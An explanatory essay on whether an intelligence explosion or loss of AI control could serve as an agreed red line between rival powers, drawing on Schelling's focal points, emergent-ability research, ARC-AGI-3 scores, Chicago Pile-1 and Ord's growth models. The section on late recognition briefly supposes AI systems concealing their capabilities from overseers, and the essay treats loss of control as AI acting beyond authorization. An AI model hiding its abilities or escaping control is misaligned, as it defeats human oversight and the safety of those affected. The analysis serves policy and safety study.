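# AI discontinuities that become visible only after they are crossed

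## The argument and the terms it depends on

Governments have restricted dangerous technologies before, usually by setting a specific limit, such as a ban on poison gas or nuclear tests, or a cap on the number of missiles. People who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) have looked for a similar limit that rival powers such as the United States and China could agree on. But the two developments they have most reason to fear may be recognizable only after they have happened, which would make them of little use as limits.

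One of these developments is an intelligence explosion. It would come from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then contribute more. This process may speed up, level off or run away, and it counts as an intelligence explosion if it compresses years of AI progress into months or less. The other development is loss of control, in which AI systems act outside what their operators authorized. Loss of control can be brief and reversible, but the kind people fear is permanent. In their severe forms, both developments would be discontinuities, meaning changes of kind or jumps far larger than expected from the preceding trend.

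### Why rivals need a line that both can see

No court can make rival great powers comply with an agreement, so each keeps it for as long as it expects the other to, and the main penalty for a breach is the injured side's response. Before responding, the injured side has to notice the breach and be confident that the other side knows where the line was, because otherwise its response looks like an unprovoked attack. If it notices and does nothing, it has in effect consented to the breach.

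In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explained how such lines come about. He began with people who want to cooperate but cannot talk. He asked a few dozen people to imagine meeting someone in New York City without having agreed on a place or time. A majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. He called such a solution a focal point, an option that parties settle on without an explicit deal because each expects the other to see it as the obvious one. A focal point has to be unique as well as prominent. On a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven people who picked the house all met, while the four who picked crossroads each picked a different one.

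Focal points also worked when the players' interests diverged. Schelling had his subjects command opposing forces on a map with a river and draw the line their troops would occupy. If the two lines overlapped or left a gap, the forces would clash. Fourteen of 22 commanders on one side and 14 of 23 on the other drew their line exactly along the river. Among those who preferred some other line, 55 of the 56 possible pairings failed. The sample was small, and Schelling called it unscientific. The result is decent evidence that rivals can coordinate in this way, but it doesn't show how often governments do.

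### What makes a line hold

A party that bargains along a scale has trouble justifying stopping at one point rather than the next. Schelling observed that someone who has demanded 60 percent can retreat to 50 and hold there, but if he retreats to 49, the other side will assume that he is going to keep sliding. He can defend 50 percent by asking "If not here, where?" even if the number has no special merit.

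Schelling thought that limits in war follow the same logic. Armies did not use gas in the Second World War. A rule of "no gas" needed no explanation, while "some gas" would have raised questions about how much, against whom and after what warning. In Korea both sides could recognize a limit at atomic weapons, but Schelling doubted that they could have tacitly agreed on a maximum bomb size. The United States gave the French in Indochina equipment but no troops. Sending no troops is a clear limit because a government that sends a few cannot easily show how many more will follow.

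Differences of degree cause trouble partly because a scale offers too many candidate points, so expectations scatter over them as they did over the crossroads. One side can also creep along the scale, because a small step past any one point looks much like the step before it, and the other side has little reason to treat it as the moment to respond.

The most important qualitative limit is the one against using nuclear weapons. Strategists called it a firebreak, after the strip of cleared ground that stops a forest fire, because it is a conspicuous gap between two kinds of conduct at which escalation can stop. *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling's Nobel lecture (2005), points out that by about 1960 engineers could make nuclear weapons with a smaller explosive yield than the largest conventional bombs. The prohibition still covered these small weapons, although the damage they did no longer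 set them apart. Opponents of the neutron bomb, which would kill by radiation and do comparatively little damage to buildings, relied on the same distinction when they argued that commanders would be tempted to use it and that its use would prepare the way for larger weapons.

In Schelling's account, the line was strong because each side believed that the other acknowledged the same limit, not because of the effects of the weapons on either side of it. He thought a limit usually needs some feature that distinguishes it from nearby alternatives, but that feature can be flimsy. In Korea, it was a parallel of latitude. Round numbers also attract agreement. After governments had considered many formulas for contributions to a postwar relief agency, they settled on a flat one percent of gross national product. Precedent has influence too, often far more than logic justifies, as when one Middle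 Eastern oil-royalty deal after another converged on an even split.

Precedent can also grow stronger over time. Schelling noted that President Johnson treated the years themselves as a reason for restraint when he said in 1964 that no nation had used an atomic weapon for "19 peril-filled years". But people can deliberately weaken an expectation. John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, called the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons false in 1953 and wanted to break it down. Arms controllers later opposed even the use of nuclear explosives to dig harbours and canals, because it would accustom the world to nuclear explosions.

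This history is less reassuring for two equal rivals than it first appears. Schelling conceded that his cases of restraint all concerned possible use against a country without nuclear weapons, and that fear of retaliation explained much of the restraint between the United States and the Soviet Union. His own advice was not always consistent with the firebreak either. In a 1961 memo on the Berlin crisis, which President Kennedy read, he proposed that nuclear weapons, if used, should serve as signals of risk. Paul Nitze, a senior defense official, thought this foolish because if the Americans used three, the Soviets might use six, and the Americans would then use twelve. In a critical account of the episode in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, the historian Francis Gavin (2026) takes it as a sign that Schelling wanted both to calm the rivalry and to exploit its dangers. Nitze's sequence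 also illustrates the case for the firebreak, since he saw no number at which either side would have to stop once both had passed it.

### The argument in steps

Applied to AI, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. An agreement between rivals with no enforcer above them needs a line that both can recognize in time to respond.
2. AI capability mostly rises by degree, so most points along the way offer no natural break.
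3. The likeliest exceptions are an intelligence explosion and loss of control.
4. People will probably recognize either of them late, when it is already under way or over.
5. By then a response may be impossible.
6. The line therefore has to move upstream, which means placing the limit before the feared event, so that there is still time to act when someone reaches it.
7. Upstream there are only quantities, and any line has to use one of them as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the danger itself.

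Different people have stated different parts of this argument. Schelling argued for the need for a recognizable line, though he wrote about bombs and borders. *Where are the red lines for AI?*, a 2022 forum post, covers much of the middle and end of the argument. It asks what a global law against dangerous AI would have to forbid, expects gray areas rather than an exact tipping point, and concludes that the line must lie somewhere below human-level ability. A commenter on the post also wanted a wide safety margin, since some actors would try to cross the line anyway.

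The best-known statement of the claim that recognition comes late is an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the safety of advanced AI. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) announced the essay and quoted its forecast for those who wait for certainty: "Not act until it's too late to help much, in the best case". None of these writers combines the seven steps into a single argument about rival powers, so none of them is responsible for the whole.

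The third step is more of an assumption than the others. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's essay, one reader asked for evidence that AI would pass human ability suddenly, given that narrow systems had done so only after years of investment. Others answered that general reasoning might carry over quickly from one field to the next, just as humans took up biochemistry and nuclear engineering without evolving further. If progress is gradual throughout, the intelligence explosion is no longer a natural break, and the case for drawing a line at some chosen quantity gets stronger, though the matter becomes less urgent.

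### The missing fire alarm

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly AI that can do the full range of intellectual work people do. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky observed that people who see smoke seeping into a room have better reason to believe in a fire than people who only hear a bell. The bell still empties the building, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He cited a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Latané and Darley in which smoke filled a room where students were answering a questionnaire. Five of eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students who sat alone responded 75 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for those who sat with two actors feigning indifference.

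On this view, signs of approaching AGI will always be ambiguous, like smoke that may not mean a fire. When the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, observers could conclude that machines had come closer to general intelligence or that chess was easier than anyone had thought. Yudkowsky thinks the second lesson was the larger one. Even people doing the work can misjudge how close a breakthrough is. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident in 1939 that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, and he ran one three years later.

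These are selected cases, and Yudkowsky admits that people also said "decades" when the answer was decades. They are better evidence for the modest conclusion that expert confidence carries little information about timing than for his flat prediction that no alarm will ever come. He was also writing about researchers who put off safety work, who would all want to act once they agreed that the danger was real. Rivals have a harder problem because the side that is ahead gains by disputing the evidence. Schelling had already described the method, which is to find several definitions for every term and add enough noise to drown the signal.

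One commenter on the essay, however, suggested that a "semi-arbitrary advance" in AI might serve as a fire alarm if people had trained themselves beforehand to act on it. People respond to real fire alarms largely because schools have drilled them since childhood. The suggestion is close to Schelling's view of limits, and it gives some hope that an upstream line could work even if its exact position is arbitrary.

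A nuclear detonation needs no such preparation because it is unmistakable the same day; most of the world learned that atomic weapons existed from the headlines about Hiroshima. A government also has to decide to use a nuclear weapon, so the threat of a response can influence the decision. And the first use of a small weapon is not yet a general nuclear war, so catastrophe may still be avoided after the firebreak is crossed. An intelligence explosion, by contrast, might begin without anyone choosing it, and with permanent loss of control, the crossing and the catastrophe could be the same event.

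### Why recognition comes late

"Late" covers three problems that call for different remedies.

Sometimes the criterion requires months of data. Suppose two governments agree to act if AI progress runs at four times its former pace for a full quarter. They can't confirm this until the quarter ends, after a year's worth of progress at the old rate, and the analysis takes more time. A shorter window would allow an earlier finding but produce more false alarms, because progress is uneven from month to month.

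Even a perfect record may fit several futures. Imagine two quantities that start at 1 and at first grow at almost the same rate, but one will keep doubling while the other will level off at 100. After two doublings of the first, they stand at 4 and about 3.9, and no real measurement of AI capability is precise enough to tell those apart. After seven doublings they stand at 128 and about 56. The difference is then obvious, but most of the time for preparation has gone. Which course a real process takes depends on how strongly each improvement feeds the next, and an outsider would have to estimate that strength from the same ambiguous early data.

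The last problem lies with the people or institutions that would have to read the measurements and act on them, so shorter windows and better models do not help. AI systems might conceal what they can do, or a developer might conceal it for them. Events might also move faster than officials can meet and decide, leaving them in charge only formally. In the worst case, officials fully understand what has happened but can no longer do anything about it.

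Leading indicators, which appear before an event, would be more useful than lagging indicators, which appear only once it is under way. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni put his hope in "canaries", early signs that human-level AI is near. A contributor to the forum discussion *New article from Oren Etzioni* objected that canaries help only if the warning comes well before AGI arrives. Even a leading indicator can come too late for governments to negotiate, which may well take years.

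### Arbitrary place and loose link

Several quantities could serve as upstream proxies. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, and some laws already refer to it. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. Breakout time, a term from nuclear diplomacy, is the time a party would need to get from what an agreement allows to the dangerous capability itself. *Where are the red lines for AI?* gives a longer list of properties that might matter, including breadth of capability, complexity, opaqueness, the system's awareness of its place in the world, and computing power. An inspector could count operations or parameters, but opaqueness has no agreed unit, and the post leaves open whether any of these properties has an absolute threshold.

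Such lines are arbitrary because nothing distinguishes the exact value from the values just above and below it. Schelling proposed a test in which people write down a limit on the use of nuclear weapons without consulting each other, and win a prize if all their answers agree. He predicted that anyone who wrote something more elaborate than a simple, discrete limit would match few others or none. If two governments took the same test about AI, it is hard to see what they would both write apart from "none" or "no limit". Negotiators can instead write a number into a treaty, and a round number will do better than other numbers. But its arbitrariness becomes a problem again when one side is slightly over the limit and asks what harm the last few percent could do.

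A loose link between the proxy and the danger is a separate problem from an arbitrarily placed line. The proxy can rise without the danger, or stay still while the danger rises. The red-lines post uses breadth as its measure, but gives the example of a narrow system with superhuman skill in strategy and persuasion that might bring about a nuclear war without being able to recognize an image. A commenter described the opposite case, a system with human-level ability in most fields that poses no existential threat because it only imitates what a skilled person would do next. Placing the line further upstream leaves more time, but also gives the proxy and the danger more ways to diverge. Convention can make an arbitrary line workable, as it did for the thirty-eighth parallel, but shared expectation won't make compute track danger if it doesn't already.

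The claim that only quantities exist upstream may be too strong. The same post lists a system continuing to change itself after training as a danger sign, and whether a system does this looks like a difference in kind. A rule against any AI contribution to building AI would have some of the simplicity of "no gas". But someone would have to define "contribution", and the definition would probably bring back the question of how much.

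The missile limits of the Cold War are a historical example of a loose link. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted numerical ceilings in the 1972 strategic arms agreements and then, as Gavin recounts, competed on things the ceilings did not count. The Americans spent enormous sums on accuracy, stealth, speed and mobility, in weapons such as the MX and Trident D-5 missiles and the B-1 bomber, and Gavin thinks the result was arguably less stable than what came before. The two governments had reached their basic understanding over Germany and Berlin in 1963, when the nuclear balance was lopsided, and he concludes that political accommodation has to come before limits on technology. If this one historian's reading is right, even a well-placed line would hold only between rivals who had already settled enough of their other disputes to want it to.

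## Emergent abilities: jumps that appear or vanish with the test used

The case for an upstream line assumes that AI could change in kind with little warning. Researchers can test a modest version of that assumption on language models, because developers train them at many sizes and give each the same tests. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. As developers add training compute and parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the model's average error in predicting the next token falls along a smooth curve, which researchers have traced over more than seven orders of magnitude. Scores on particular tasks often don't follow such a smooth curve.

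### Abilities that small models lacked

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They collected dozens of examples from earlier work. In a typical one, the score stays near random guessing while compute grows a hundredfold or more, and then climbs steeply.

One of their tasks was arithmetic: adding and subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero until about 2 × 10²² FLOP (13 billion parameters), where its score jumped. Google's LaMDA made the same jump only at about 10²³ FLOP (68 billion parameters). The compute needed for this ability therefore differed between models, and Wei and colleagues noted that better training data might reduce it.

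Another task, Word in Context, tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing, and neither did DeepMind's Chinchilla, trained with about 5 × 10²³ FLOP. GPT-3's developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was to blame, and suggested building a model of similar size with a different design. Google then trained PaLM with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about five times as much as Chinchilla, and it scored above chance without such a redesign. People discovered this jump only by crossing it, and the earlier failures had suggested the wrong explanation. It is less clear how sudden the jump was, because the next smaller PaLM used only about a tenth of the compute and there was no PaLM model in between.

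### How a scoring rule makes a jump

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a model gets each token right with probability p, and an answer counts only if all of its L tokens are right. If the tokens are independent, the model gets the whole answer right with probability p to the power L.

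| Chance that each token is right | 10-token answers fully right | 20-token answers fully right | Average wrong tokens per 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% | 1% | 4 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 12% | 2 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 36% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 82% | 0.2 |

When p, the probability of getting each token right, rises from 0.80 to 0.95, the share of fully correct ten-token answers rises from about 11 to about 60 percent. For twenty-token answers, it rises from about 1 to about 36 percent, which on a chart would look like an ability appearing suddenly. Yet the average number of wrong tokens in those twenty-token answers falls only from four to one. Real tokens aren't independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues admit, but a formula that treats them as independent reproduces the general shape of the published curves.

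A small test makes the effect worse. A model that gets 1.2 percent of answers right has nearly a one in three chance of scoring zero on a 100-question test. A model with a 0.60 chance of getting each token right would get only about one in 27,000 twenty-token answers fully right.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. They kept the models' answers but changed the scoring to count how many tokens someone would have to correct. Scores then improved steadily instead of jumping. When they kept the strict scoring and added many more questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, they found that over 92 percent of the claimed jumps occurred under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. They also produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported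 one, by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

Wei and colleagues had already conceded that exact matching could hide gradual gains, but they called this an incomplete explanation because jumps also occurred on multiple-choice tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues had a good reply for LaMDA, whose jumps on such tasks disappeared when they gave credit for the probability the model put on the right option. The evidence that the test produced the jump is strong, at least for arithmetic.

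An all-or-nothing score may still be the right one. Someone dialing a phone number needs every digit, and an attacker whose plan has twenty steps gets little from completing nineteen. If a dangerous act requires a long chain of successes, the ability to carry it out may appear abruptly even though the reliability of each step has risen smoothly for years. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI concluded from the work of Schaeffer and colleagues that artificial general intelligence will be foreseeable. Foreseeing it would require knowing which smooth quantity to measure and what level of it is enough.

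### Predicting a jump from something smoother

Wei and colleagues measured the most obvious smooth quantity, the loss, on six BIG-Bench tasks. The loss is lower the more probability a model assigns to the correct answer. It improved even among small models whose scores were close to chance, so the scores didn't reflect all of the models' progress. But the researchers couldn't tell from the loss at what scale the scores would rise.

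The arithmetic above suggests why these jumps are hard to forecast. If a forecaster expects p to reach 0.92 and it reaches 0.95, the error in p is small, but the predicted accuracy on twenty-token answers is 19 percent and the actual accuracy is 36 percent. For most real tasks, the number of steps is unknown, so the forecaster also has to guess the exponent.

Later work has made claims of emergence more careful but has not settled the dispute. *Measuring Emergent Capabilities of LLMs for Software Engineering* (2024) treats emergence as a property of the combination of model, task, metric and prompt, so changing any of them may remove it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that averaging easy and hard questions together can create a threshold that neither group shows alone. By contrast, *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports discontinuities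 in small models and likens them to the jumps in large ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

Researchers have tried to predict jumps by fine-tuning models (training them further on a narrower task), by measuring very low success rates more finely, and by studying how the loss behaves during training. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) builds on these attempts and claims that forecasters can predict emergence for individual training runs, with calibrated margins of error. If this holds up, it would help a developer watching its own run. It would help a rival government much less, because the government doesn't see the data and the forecast extends only to the end of that run. Someone also has to choose which ability to look for. Where researchers have chosen an ability and have a sensitive measure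 of it, as with arithmetic, they could have predicted much of the rise.

### From 0.50 to 62.7 percent in six months

A more recent jump is harder to classify. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the ARC Prize Foundation's benchmark of small games, in which players must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The foundation kept only games that at least two of ten untrained people could finish. The best AI system in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 percent. On September 3, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

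In between, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent, according to Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. Claude Opus 5 then reached 30.2 percent in July. In hindsight, progress was fast but fairly regular, with each record roughly two to five times the one before. At the time, the early steps were easy to dismiss. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the foundation's paper on the previous version of the test, advises against reading meaning into scores below 5 percent because they probably reflect noise. That is reasonable when comparing two weak models, but it also means ignoring the part of the curve where a warning would have been most useful.

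The scoring again exaggerates the jump. For each level of a game, ARC Prize divides the number of actions a typical human needed by the number the AI took, then squares the result. An AI that matches the human scores 100 percent, one that takes twice as many actions scores 25 percent, and one that takes four times as many scores about 6 percent. But the squaring probably isn't the main cause of the jump, because ARC Prize observed that the best systems tend either to miss how a game works or, once they grasp it, to play about as efficiently as people do. Systems therefore lost most of the missing points in March by failing to understand the game at all.

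The people who built the test expected AI systems to keep needing more actions than humans, even in games they could solve. ARC Prize now acknowledges that this was mistaken. Amateur forecasters did somewhat better at anticipating the rise. In June, Manifold's *When will the first model reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?*, a small play-money market, implied a 52 percent chance that this would happen before 2027. Manifold's *Above human scores on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026?* had a higher threshold and stood at 16 percent in May. One trader there put the chance below 1 percent, and another expected a score between 4 and 25 percent by the end of the year. In July, after the 7.8 percent result, Alberto remarked that the benchmark would be saturated by December if the line on the chart were extended.

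A few people thought some months ahead that the rise had a fair chance of happening, though none could say in which month. They also had a precedent in the first version of the test. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2024), François Chollet, the benchmark's creator, recalled that scores on that version had taken four years to go from 0 to 5 percent. OpenAI's o3 then scored 75.7 percent, which he called surprising.

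Part of the recent rise may come from targeted training. Opus 5 was the first Anthropic model developed after the games' format became public, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* calls such training plausible but unproven. On Witness, a private benchmark of similar puzzles, Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor.

The result also depends on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. Astra's 62.7 percent comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which gives every company's models the same minimal interface. Astra scored 99.9 percent when ARC Prize ran it on a harness that uses OpenAI's own tools for preserving the model's hidden reasoning and condensing long histories. Sol's 7.8 percent came from the Standard harness, so the like-for-like comparison is with Astra's 62.7 percent, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness,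 not the model* points out that many reports compare it with the 99.9 percent.

Better software had already raised the scores of earlier models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes a tripling of Sol's score to two software settings. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives the new score as 38.3 percent. That is about three times the 13.3 percent Sol had scored on the public games, which are easier than the private games used for the 7.8 percent score. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) reported near-perfect scores on the public games with models available in July, but ARC Prize has not verified them. Some of the ability that seemed to appear in September may therefore have been achievable earlier. If two governments had set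 a limit based on this test, they would also have had to agree on the harness, the software used to run the model. The side with better software could have passed the limit while its official score was still low.

### Ape and human brains

Even if better measures showed smooth progress everywhere, the outcome could still be a difference in kind. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend this possibility by comparing apes with humans in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that some measures of AI, such as the time horizon, have risen smoothly, but point out that human brains also developed by small steps. A chimpanzee's brain has much the same parts as ours, and the main anatomical difference is that ours is three or four times larger. Yet humans have been to the Moon without having an extra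 brain module for engineering.

The comparison between humans and chimpanzees shows that gradual changes in a brain can lead to very large differences in achievement, but it is weaker evidence that the effect will be sudden. People with brains like ours lived for well over a hundred thousand years before anyone built a city, and much of what now separates us from chimpanzees accumulated through language and teaching. Reaching the Moon is also an all-or-nothing measure. The difference it records is real, since humans have done it and chimpanzees are no nearer to doing it, but a finer measure, such as the number of tools a group could make or how much it passed on to its children, would presumably show many intermediate stages.

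The factor of three or four also does not carry over to AI. By the supplement's own figures, GPT-3 had more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2, yet the two models did not differ the way apes and humans do. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that language and science may not act as thresholds for AI, because AI systems had some knowledge of both from the beginning. They also say their larger argument about the danger of superintelligence does not depend on a sudden jump.

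Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison is more useful for considering what an observer could have noticed. In *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?*, they argue that someone examining only the brains would have struggled to tell which ones could support a society that walks on the Moon. Brain size would have been easy to measure but would not have helped locate the important threshold. A better measure would have had to track whatever made the difference. That might have been communication, abstract thought or several abilities maturing together, and they say nobody knows which.

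## Runaway feedback in the first nuclear reactor and in AI research

The physicists who built the first nuclear reactor knew which quantity determined whether a chain reaction would sustain itself, and they could measure it. The reactor, Chicago Pile-1, was a stack of graphite and uranium in a squash court under the stands of Stagg Field in Chicago. On December 2, 1942, it produced the world's first self-sustaining chain reaction, which was a change of kind rather than degree. Enrico Fermi, who led the team, had doubted in 1939 that such a reaction was possible, but by late 1942 he could calculate which layer of bricks would start it.

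### Neutron counts at Chicago Pile-1

When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases energy and about two more neutrons, which may split other nuclei. Many neutrons instead escape from the pile or are absorbed by impurities. The Nuclear Museum defines the multiplication factor as the average number of neutrons from a fission that cause another reaction. If the factor is below 1, every chain dies out, but if it is above 1, the reaction grows until something stops it. A larger pile loses a smaller share of its neutrons through its surface, so the builders could raise the factor by adding layers.

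The pile's builders could see the factor approaching 1 before it got there. Uranium emits a few neutrons spontaneously, and each of them starts a chain. With a factor of 0.9, the average chain contains ten neutrons (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on). With a factor of 0.99, it contains a hundred. The number of neutrons in the pile therefore climbs as the factor nears 1, while the reaction still cannot sustain itself.

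*Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi 1952) describes how the team used this. Every night they left an indium foil near the center of the pile, and in the morning they measured how radioactive the neutrons had made it. The count was hard to extrapolate because it rises steeply as the pile nears criticality, so Fermi divided the square of the pile's effective radius by the count. This ratio would stay constant as the pile grew if the material's factor in an infinitely large pile were exactly 1. If that factor is above 1, the ratio falls, and it reaches zero at the size where the reaction sustains itself.

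| Layers built | Foil count per minute | Radius squared divided by count |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 |
| 25 | 148 | 270 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |
| 57 | rises without limit | – |

The ratio's decline indicated a threshold at about layer 56. The decline wasn't perfectly straight, so a line through the figures for layers 25 and 36 would have predicted layer 49 or 50. That was six or seven layers too early, which was a safe error, and later readings reduced it. The raw counts would have given much poorer warning, since the count at layer 36 was still under 4 percent of the count at layer 54. The choice of scale also determined whether progress in language models looked gradual or sudden, but in Chicago a good scale showed where the threshold was as well.

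Advance calculations had been less accurate. The team had tested samples of the graphite and uranium lattice beforehand, but according to the U.S. Government's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the pile reached its critical size at three quarters of the height given by the most cautious estimates. Fermi concluded that the earlier tests had put the factor too low by about 0.003 or 0.004, several times the 0.0006 by which the finished pile exceeded 1. Without the counts during construction, the builders could have passed the threshold while believing they had many layers to go.

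They also took precautions well before the critical layer. They inserted strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, and took them out once a day to check how close the pile was to going critical. Any one strip was enough to hold the factor below 1. Atomic Archive's *Computations Forecast Success* recounts that the crew placed the last layer on December 1. By then the government had negotiated with du Pont over a $350 million plant based on the unproved pile.

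The next day they withdrew the last strip in stages. According to Atomic Archive's *Assembly for the Test*, at each stage Fermi pointed to the spot on the graph where the pen would level off, and it did. The only surprise came before lunch, when the automatic control rod slammed into the pile. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's office of scientific information, the crew had set it too low during a safety check. In the afternoon Fermi announced, "Now it will become self-sustaining", and this time the trace kept rising. The reaction reached about half a watt before the safety rods stopped it.

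The intensity of the first reactor rose slowly because a small percentage of neutrons come out some time after fission instead of at the moment it happens. With all the cadmium removed, the intensity doubled about once a minute. Each generation had 1.0006 times as many neutrons as the one before, so a doubling took about 1,155 generations, and the average generation lasted about a twentieth of a second. If all the neutrons had come out at the moment of fission and each generation had lasted, say, a thousandth of a second, the intensity would have doubled about every 1.2 seconds. With a rod only a centimeter from its critical position, the changes took hours, and Fermi found that an operator could keep the pile steady by moving a rod slightly now and then.

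The team had a warning before the threshold because the chains started by stray neutrons lengthened as the pile grew, and it had time to react afterward because a small share of the neutrons were delayed. These causes were separate, so another process could easily give a warning but no time to react, or the reverse.

### An equation for AI research

Recursive self-improvement in AI is a loop of a similar shape. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from an equation that economists often use for such loops:

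dA/dt = k × A^r

Here A is a measure of AI capability and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises. The constant k sets the pace, and r measures how strongly capability feeds back into progress. If r is 1, doubling capability doubles the speed of progress, and growth is exponential. If r is below 1, capability keeps rising but its percentage growth rate falls. If r is above 1, the percentage growth rate rises too, and the solution reaches infinity at a finite time.

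Ord calls this last case singular growth. He doubts that anyone in the field expects a real infinity. The claim is that the curve might fit well for a while, possibly across a very large range of capability, before some limit slows growth.

In a model by the economist Charles Jones, ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and people who work at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. Both effects lower r. Automation raises r because more efficient AI lets the same chips run more artificial researchers. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, r equals 1 + λ − β, where λ is at most 1 and falls with duplication, and β rises with the difficulty of finding new ideas. Growth runs away only if λ is larger than β. Both numbers summarize how an entire field works, and no instrument can measure them directly the way a foil measures neutrons.

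### Three curves that start together

The early data reveal little, as an example shows. If k is 1 per year and A starts at 1, the equation gives A = (1 + 0.2t)^5 for r = 0.8, e^t for r = 1, and 1/(1 − 0.2t)^5 for r = 1.2, with t in years.

| Time | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.61 | 1.65 | 1.69 |
| 1 year | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 years | 5.4 | 7.4 | 12.9 |
| 3 years | 10 | 20 | 98 |
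| 4 years | 19 | 55 | 3,125 |

The third curve reaches infinity after five years. It is less than a quarter higher than the lowest curve at the end of the first year, but more than nine times as high by the end of the third.

Published measurements of AI progress are much too rough to detect the first-year gap. Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress, the fall in the computing power needed for a given performance as methods improve. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) collects several estimates. Epoch, a research group that tracks AI trends, found that the training efficiency of language models doubled about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Efficiency therefore improved about 2.8 times a year, with a range from 1.8 to 5.3. All three first-year values in the example (2.5,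 2.7 and 3.1) fall inside this range.

Other estimates vary more widely. One informal analysis implies that the cost of running a language model of a given quality fell about tenfold a year, though this includes the effects of cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. Image recognition improved less than twofold a year. According to a rough analysis of a short period, training efficiency for a system that played the video game Dota doubled every 25 days.

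An analyst could track changes in the doubling time instead of the totals, which is better because a constant measurement bias would cancel out. In the example, all three curves start with a doubling time of 8.3 months. After a year the doubling times are 10, 8.3 and 6.7 months, so the analyst has to detect a shift of less than two months when Epoch's interval for the doubling time spans nine. After three years they are 13.3, 8.3 and 3.3 months, and the difference is obvious without statistics.

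### Growth that accelerates without running away

Even a rising percentage growth rate does not prove that growth will become singular. When Ord replaces the power of A with A × log A, the solution is a double exponential, in which the exponent grows exponentially. If A starts at 2, it reaches about 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three. It eventually exceeds every ordinary exponential but remains finite at every date.

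To tell the two kinds of growth apart, Ord adds up the time each small gain in capability takes, from the starting level to infinity. With r above 1, the later gains come so quickly that the total is finite, and the curve has a vertical asymptote. With A × log A, the total is infinite. That equation might hold if having more colleagues helped each researcher a little, so that each of A researchers contributed in proportion to log A.

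AI improves in steps, because someone or something has to design a successor, train it, test it and put it to work. Ord calls the duration of one such cycle the generation time, a term he takes from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. If every cycle takes at least a month, only finitely many fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so capability cannot reach infinity on any date, however large the individual steps are. If AI improved continuously instead, growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity would be a curiosity, because few equations describe it.

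Singular growth therefore requires generation times that shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. Suppose AIs doing research take two years to double the speed of computers. Running on the faster machines, they need one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If the generations instead lasted 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, their sum would be infinite, and the growth wouldn't be singular no matter how much capability multiplied in each generation.

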